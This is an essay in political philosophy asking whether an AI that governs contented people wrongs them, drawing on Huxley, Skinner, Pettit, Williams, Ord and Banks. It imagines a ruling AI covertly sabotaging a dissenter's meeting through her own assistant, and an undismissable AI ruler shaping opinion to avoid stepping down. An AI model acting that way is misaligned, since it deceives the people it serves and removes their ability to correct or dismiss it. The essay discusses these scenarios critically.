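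Some punishments don't need an officer. In February 2022, Canadian banks acting on the government's emergency orders froze more than 200 accounts during a truckers' protest in Ottawa. Police cleared the streets, but the freezes could stop a protester buying diesel without anyone touching him. This is a mild form of Homelessness, since it shuts people out of a system they can't do without. The banks unfroze most accounts within days, and a federal judge later found the use of emergency powers unreasonable, a check that might not exist under a ruling AI.

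On the evidence so far, making people content is much harder than finding those who are discontented. AI's effects on opinions mostly faded within months, and heavy chatbot users tended to be lonelier. A ruling AI in the near future would probably also be better at finding discontented people than at cheering them up, so it would have reason to do some of each.

In a city of a million people, watching everyone at the Stasi's ratio would take about 5,600 officers. If comfort keeps 99% of them quiet, only 10,000 need attention, and 56 officers could watch them. Finding those 10,000 still means watching everybody, but AI greatly reduces the labor this takes. The mixture of comfort and force transfers better to rule by AI than comfort alone, because it doesn't depend on the cooperation of people who resist.

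A ruling AI's force might not even look like force. Suppose the woman who wants her vote back uses the assistant that keeps her diary to book a hall for a meeting. The AI would not need to arrest her. Her payment could fail, the hall could turn out to be full, and half the invitations could arrive a day late. She might never learn that anyone had refused her anything, and like Vashti she would probably complain to the system that had caused the trouble.

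## Whether rule over contented people is still a wrong

The woman who wants her vote back has a clear complaint, because the AI has stopped her from holding a meeting. It is harder to say whether the AI wrongs her neighbours, who like it and never wanted a meeting. If told that it was wronging them, they might reasonably ask how.

In chapters 16 and 17 of *Brave New World*, after the hospital riot, Mustapha Mond and John the Savage argue about people like the neighbours.

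### Mond's case and the Savage's

In Huxley's text the points come up as the conversation wanders. In a more logical order, Mond's are:

1. A society must be stable, because war and economic collapse make everybody miserable.
2. People who want things they can't have make a society unstable.
3. A government can prevent this by making sure people want only what it can give them. It then provides those things, and they are happy.
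4. Such a society can't have great art, free science or religion. Nobody can write tragedies where nobody suffers, any discovery might upset the arrangements, and people turn to God to make up for losses that the citizens no longer have.
5. A society must therefore choose between those things and happiness.
6. Happiness is the right choice, because it is what most people want.
7. Nobody can fairly call the citizens degraded, because that means judging them by some other society's standards.

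John makes most of his case through Shakespeare:

1. Some things are good whether or not anybody wants them. *Othello* is better than the feelies, even if no Londoner can understand it.
2. Courage, self-denial and devotion to God are among these things, and people can have them only if there is something to fear, resist or lose.
3. The World State has removed everything of that kind. "Nothing costs enough here," John says.
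4. Its citizens' pleasures therefore degrade them, although they don't notice.
5. So a person can reasonably prefer danger and pain to comfort, and ought to be free to.

Mond replies that John is claiming the right to be unhappy, which includes the right to such things as syphilis, cancer, hunger, typhoid and torture. After a long silence John claims them all, and Mond tells him he is welcome to them.

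Farrell (2023), in *Aldous Huxley and the Rebels against Happiness*, calls the scene a standoff between two men who understand each other completely but are committed to different values. Mond makes a similar point when he says you can't play one game by the rules of another. But he doesn't keep to his own rules. He says that *Othello* is of course better than the feelies, that he sometimes regrets giving up science, and that there quite probably is a God. If there is, his government is hiding an important truth from people as well as sparing them a consolation they don't need. His fourth point is also a claim about facts. He argues for it but offers no test of it, since the experiments he describes, on Cyprus and in Ireland, were about castes and working hours.

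John's argument is weaker at the end. Courage doesn't require diseases like typhoid, since a mountaineer can be brave in a country with good hospitals. John accepts Mond's whole list out of defiance, when he could have asked why people couldn't have the poetry without the diseases.

John's right to be unhappy gives him very little. When he asks the next morning to go to the islands with Bernard and Helmholtz, Mond refuses because he wants to continue the experiment. John and Mond have argued at length about what is worth having, but hardly at all about who should decide. Mond settled that question when they met, by remarking that he makes the laws and so can break them with impunity.

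### A government that nobody can dismiss

Suppose an AI governs a country of ten million people. Its courts are fair, its hospitals are excellent, and it lets people criticise it. In honest polls, 95% of adults approve of it, but no one can remove it from power.

In *Brave New World*, Mond would see nothing wrong with ruling contented people, and John might not see much wrong with it either. John objects to comfort, so he would dislike an elected government that made everybody comfortable just as much, and he could live quite happily under an AI that left people their Shakespeare and their dangerous sports. His protest, the best known against soft dystopia, does not really address the fact that nobody can dismiss the ruler.

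The case leaves open how the AI came to power and whether it had a hand in the 95%.

### Happiness by design

David Pearce, a British philosopher, wants to use biotechnology to end suffering. His book *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?* (2017) includes "Brave New World?", his 2000 essay answering Huxley. In the section *Things Go Wrong*, he argues that it takes "obscure metaphysics" to show that a society of scientifically engineered bliss is wrong in itself. He leaves the idea of sin, one of the things John demands in Huxley's novel, to medieval theologians.

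Pearce also points out that Huxley made the comparison unfair by depicting a World State that is not good at making people happy. Bernard is miserable for most of the novel, and the Director is publicly humiliated. Pearce expects that people with permanently high spirits would be energetic and full of ideas, since mildly euphoric people already are. If so, Mond is wrong that a happy society has to stagnate.

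In Pearce's future, individuals would control their own moods, whereas Mond's government controls its people's moods for them. But in *Consumerist*, another part of the essay, Pearce says that paradise will be addictive once people have chosen it, so people who could turn the happiness down would never want to. Charles McCormick, in *Universal Utopia. An Oxymoron?*, objects that genetic engineering goes to those who can afford it. The AI government could answer him by giving genetic engineering to everyone, and under Pearce's argument people would have little reason to want to dismiss a ruler that did.

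The psychologist B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two* (1948) describes a community designed to make people happy. About a thousand people live there in the American countryside, work around four hours a day and raise their children together. Children of three or four learn self-control by looking after a sugared lollipop, which they may eat later if they haven't licked it. A small board of Planners governs the community. The residents don't elect the board, and most take no interest in it.

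Castle, a visiting philosopher, calls this despotism. Frazier, the founder, replies that people revolt against police and prisons, never against whatever makes them want to behave as they do. He is probably right about revolts. That would make his method safe for the Planners, but Castle wanted to know whether it was fair to the members.

Walden Two is easier to defend than the World State in Brave New World because its adults can leave. The country outside still has its own newspapers and elections, and Castle, a visitor, goes home to it unconvinced. People ruled by an AI might have nowhere like that to go.

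### Did John have to choose?

The German philosopher Theodor Adorno complained in *Prisms* (1955) that Huxley's novel sets up a false choice between happiness and culture, so that anyone who wants people to be happy seems to be choosing the feelies over culture.

Adorno's best evidence is the caste system. Poor societies kept most people ignorant partly because somebody had to do the drudgery. The World State could do without the drudgery, yet it starves embryos of oxygen to produce people stupid enough to enjoy it, so Adorno concludes that the castes are superfluous. Mond comes close to admitting this when he tells John that the state could synthesise all its food but keeps a third of the population on the land, supposedly for their own good. The state therefore makes people stupid to preserve the castes, although Mond claims it does so to make them happy.

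Adorno also thought that Huxley too readily equated the mind with traditional culture such as Shakespeare. This comes close to a charge of snobbery, for which there is a good deal of evidence. Farrell cites an essay from about the time of *Brave New World* in which Huxley claimed that some experiences are precious only because a minority enjoys them. An equal society, he thought, would need secret societies and even witches' covens so that everybody could feel superior to somebody. Bode (1990), in *Aldous Huxley*, quotes a 1924 essay in which Huxley wrote that leisure benefits only people who want to do mental work. (Adorno, who despised jazz, was in no position to be superior about this.)

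Shakespeare's own audience included people who paid a penny to stand in the yard, so his plays can't have been good only because the crowd stayed away. If that were the only reason *Othello* was better than the feelies, John's first point would fail. The Londoners also have no alternative to the feelies, and that fault doesn't depend on taste. A man who had seen both and preferred the feelies would not be a victim.

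In his 1946 foreword, Huxley regretted giving John only two options, the World State and a kind of madness. Bode treats Huxley's last novel, *Island* (1962), as his answer. On the island of Pala, people combine modern medicine and birth control with Buddhist practice. They occasionally take a drug, the moksha-medicine, to see more clearly, unlike soma, which dulls awareness. Schools pick out the most suggestible children so that no demagogue can exploit them later. The Palanese govern themselves through small local bodies, rather as Tocqueville recommended, and would presumably refuse the AI's offer however good its hospitals were. At the end of the novel, a neighbouring dictator's troops take over with the help of Pala's young ruler.

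In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom takes up the more comfortable problem of what people would do if machines did everything better. He argues that far more than jobs would become pointless. A machine might choose your friend's birthday present better than you could, and a pill might replace your exercise. He thinks plenty would remain, including pleasure, rich experience, activities people do for their own sake, purposes they set themselves, and ties to other people and to traditions. A marathon runner, for example, could take a taxi but wants to run. This is a good reply to John, because it suggests that people can create things to strive for without bringing back typhoid.

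Bostrom mostly assumes that the political problems have already been solved. His book therefore gives people ruled by an AI good reason to think they can live well, but it leaves open whether they should have a say in who governs them.

### Good lives among abler machines

The science fiction novelist Iain M. Banks imagined an especially attractive society of this kind in the Culture, a civilisation of some thirty trillion people who live for centuries without illness, poverty or compulsory work. Vastly intelligent machines called Minds run its ships and habitats. In *A Few Notes on the Culture*, Banks (1994) says that humans on a starship have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

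Even so, the Culture has more politics than the AI's country. Anybody may propose a vote on any subject at any time, and everyone affected by the result, human or machine, has one vote. People may leave, though they lose access to its technology. When the Culture went to war, ships and habitats voted separately, and those that voted against the war declared themselves neutral.

Banks also gives a better account than Mond of how a society should treat pleasure drugs. Most citizens of the Culture have glands that release drugs on command, without side effects. Banks argues that if most people chose to spend their lives drugged, the society would know that something was wrong with reality and would try to improve it. Mond's government saw a similar sign when soma consumption rose in Ireland, but it responded by giving people more work.

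The weak point in the Culture's democracy is that a machine carries out the results of its votes. If the people of a habitat voted to replace the Mind that ran it, the Mind would probably step down, since Banks's Minds are mostly decent, and other Minds might insist if it refused. But the humans couldn't force it to. Banks jokes that even the most arrogant ship will at least pretend to listen to its guests.

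The blogger BorisTheBrave (2025), in *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia*, calls the Minds' control absolute and thinks they keep people in a "sugar bowl" without their knowing. Alan Jacobs (2009), writing in The New Atlantis, more mildly calls the Culture a liberal utopia with dark places and notes that its language trains people in approved ideas. One of BorisTheBrave's readers replied that the citizens have real disagreements, such as a centuries-long quarrel over a huge cable-car system. This example may support the critics more than the reader, since a cable-car system is the sort of thing a Mind could safely let people decide.

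Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, objects instead that the Minds have taken over the role of main character. In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008) he compares them with Aslan, the divine lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia books, who wins the war while the children who are supposed to be the heroes tag along. He asks readers whether they would prefer to have the same health, wealth and freedom without any Minds around, and he thinks many would for this reason. The Culture justifies its easy life by its good works in other civilisations, but a Mind could do those better and faster too.

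Yudkowsky's objection would apply to the AI government even if people could dismiss it and never did. He suggests keeping far abler minds away from people until people have grown, or creating new people emotionally suited to living alongside such minds. The second suggestion is uncomfortably close to Mond's policy, although Mond's method is much crueller. A reader of *Amputation of Destiny* argued that people need something like the Minds to protect them from would-be conquerors, and the fate of Pala supports him. But a guardian against conquerors doesn't have to run everything else, and Pala might have survived with a decent army.

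### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit gives the clearest reason to object to an AI government however well it behaves. He often illustrates it with Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House* (1879). Torvald adores his wife Nora and lets her do almost anything she likes except eat macaroons, but the law and custom of the time would let him forbid almost anything else too. Pettit thinks she is unfree even when Torvald is charming, because she does as she pleases only while he allows it.

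Nora could become less frustrated by no longer wanting macaroons, or by flattering Torvald until he relented. Pettit argues that neither would make her free. If giving up a desire were enough, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like his cell.

By this standard the AI dominates all ten million people, including the 95% who approve. Pettit would change his verdict if the people shared control over the AI through elections, courts and the ability to challenge its decisions. They would still lose some arguments, but someone whose street got the new sewage works could see that as bad luck, since she would have had as much say in the rules as anybody else.

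The philosopher Thomas Simpson objected in 2017 that this standard makes freedom impossible. Any large enough group of citizens could band together and oppress the rest, so everybody is always at somebody's mercy. Pettit's view is easier to defend if domination comes in degrees, because a million people would struggle to organise a conspiracy and might fall out over it, while an AI that already runs the courts could act without persuading anyone.

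Pettit also has to explain what contented citizens lose if the AI never mistreats them. His answer is that they lose their standing as people who don't depend on anyone's indulgence. Some people care a great deal about that standing, but it has no weight of its own in Pearce's argument.

### Approval that the ruler produced

The AI could reply that it has the people's consent. The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005) that people's acceptance of a power can't justify that power if the power itself produced the acceptance.

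One reason is that approval can stop being evidence of good government when the ruler shapes what people want. Suppose we start out thinking an AI is equally likely to govern well or badly. If polls have a 90% chance of showing 95% approval when it governs well, and a 10% chance when it governs badly, then seeing that figure should make us 90% confident that it governs well. But if the AI can shape what people want, the chance might also be 90% when it governs badly, and our confidence should stay at 50%.

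The principle shows only that the AI needs some other justification, not that it governs badly. The principle also needs limits, because every government influences its citizens' opinions, as when democratic schools teach children to value democracy. Williams's test is whether people would still hold the belief if they understood how they came to hold it. A child who learns that her school taught her to value elections can look at countries without them, and will often decide that the school was right.

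The World State passes this test too easily, though. Helmholtz tells Mond that people are always saying science is everything, and calls this a sleep-taught platitude. Bernard adds that they heard it three times a week between the ages of thirteen and seventeen. They know where the belief came from, and they still mostly hold it. Mond says that people believe things because of their conditioning, and carries on as before. So besides an explanation of where their beliefs came from, the AI's citizens would need some experience of living differently, or at least neighbours who did.

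Some Amish communities let teenagers go out into the wider world before they decide whether to be baptised, and most choose baptism. Their choice counts for something because they have an alternative. But their schooling usually ends at fourteen, which makes life outside harder, so the choice counts for less than it could.

### A dystopia that people want

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, is concerned with whether a society can ever correct its mistakes. In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about risks to humanity's whole future, he distinguishes three kinds of bad state in which the world could get permanently stuck. In the first, hardly anybody wants the situation but nobody can coordinate a way out. In the second, a small group forces it on everyone else. In the third, which he calls a desired dystopia, most people want it but are mistaken, for example because they have never recognised some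 great injustice.

Few British voters in 1780 objected to the slave trade. If they had permanently handed power to a government that faithfully followed their opinions, it might have kept providing slave ships ever since, with strong approval from voters. The people it wronged would not have been voters, so polls would have missed them.

For Ord, the AI government would be a catastrophe only if it kept people's values from changing or didn't adapt when their values improved. He could worry less than Pettit about an AI that people couldn't dismiss but that changed course as they learned, and more about a perfect democracy that voted to stop anyone from ever reconsidering.

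### Refusing at the start and changing one's mind later

The disagreements are easiest to see in two versions of the AI's country. In the first, people voted the AI in after a ten-year trial, with self-governing countries next door for comparison, and agreed that the decision was final. In the second, nobody ever asked them. AI took over one job after another until it governed, but it leaves people's opinions alone and has promised to step down if most of them want it to. Nobody could enforce the promise. The positions would probably come out like this:

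| | Voted in for good | Never asked, with a promise to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Pearce and Skinner's Frazier | Fine, if people are happy | Fine, if people are happy |
| Yudkowsky | People chose to give up the leading role | People lost the leading role without choosing |
| Williams | The original vote counts, but later approval may not | Approval counts, because the AI didn't produce it |
| Pettit | Domination | Domination, until somebody else can enforce the promise |
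| Ord | Possibly a catastrophe, because mistakes become permanent | Less worrying, for as long as the AI keeps its promise |

The first country's claim rests on a vote, but the people who voted will eventually die. Thomas Jefferson calculated from mortality tables in 1789 that most adults alive at any time would be dead in about nineteen years, and concluded that every constitution should lapse by then. People now live longer, but within a century nobody alive in the first country would have had a chance to refuse. By John Stuart Mill's reasoning, even the original voters couldn't bind themselves this way. He argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that freedom doesn't include the freedom to sell yourself into slavery, because the sale ends the freedom that was supposed to justify it.

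The second country has the better arrangement, but it depends on the AI acting in good faith and not influencing people's opinions for as long as it rules, even though slight influence could let it avoid ever having to leave.

Even someone who cares only about happiness has a reason to want people to be able to dismiss an AI ruler. If there is a 1% chance each year that something goes badly wrong with the AI, the chance of at least one such failure in fifty years is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. People might dismiss a good AI by mistake, as Frazier would expect, but they could vote it back in the following year, while a bad AI that nobody could remove would stay in power. An AI with 95% approval could expect to win a vote on its dismissal easily, so its admirers would have good reason to ask why if it refused to hold one.
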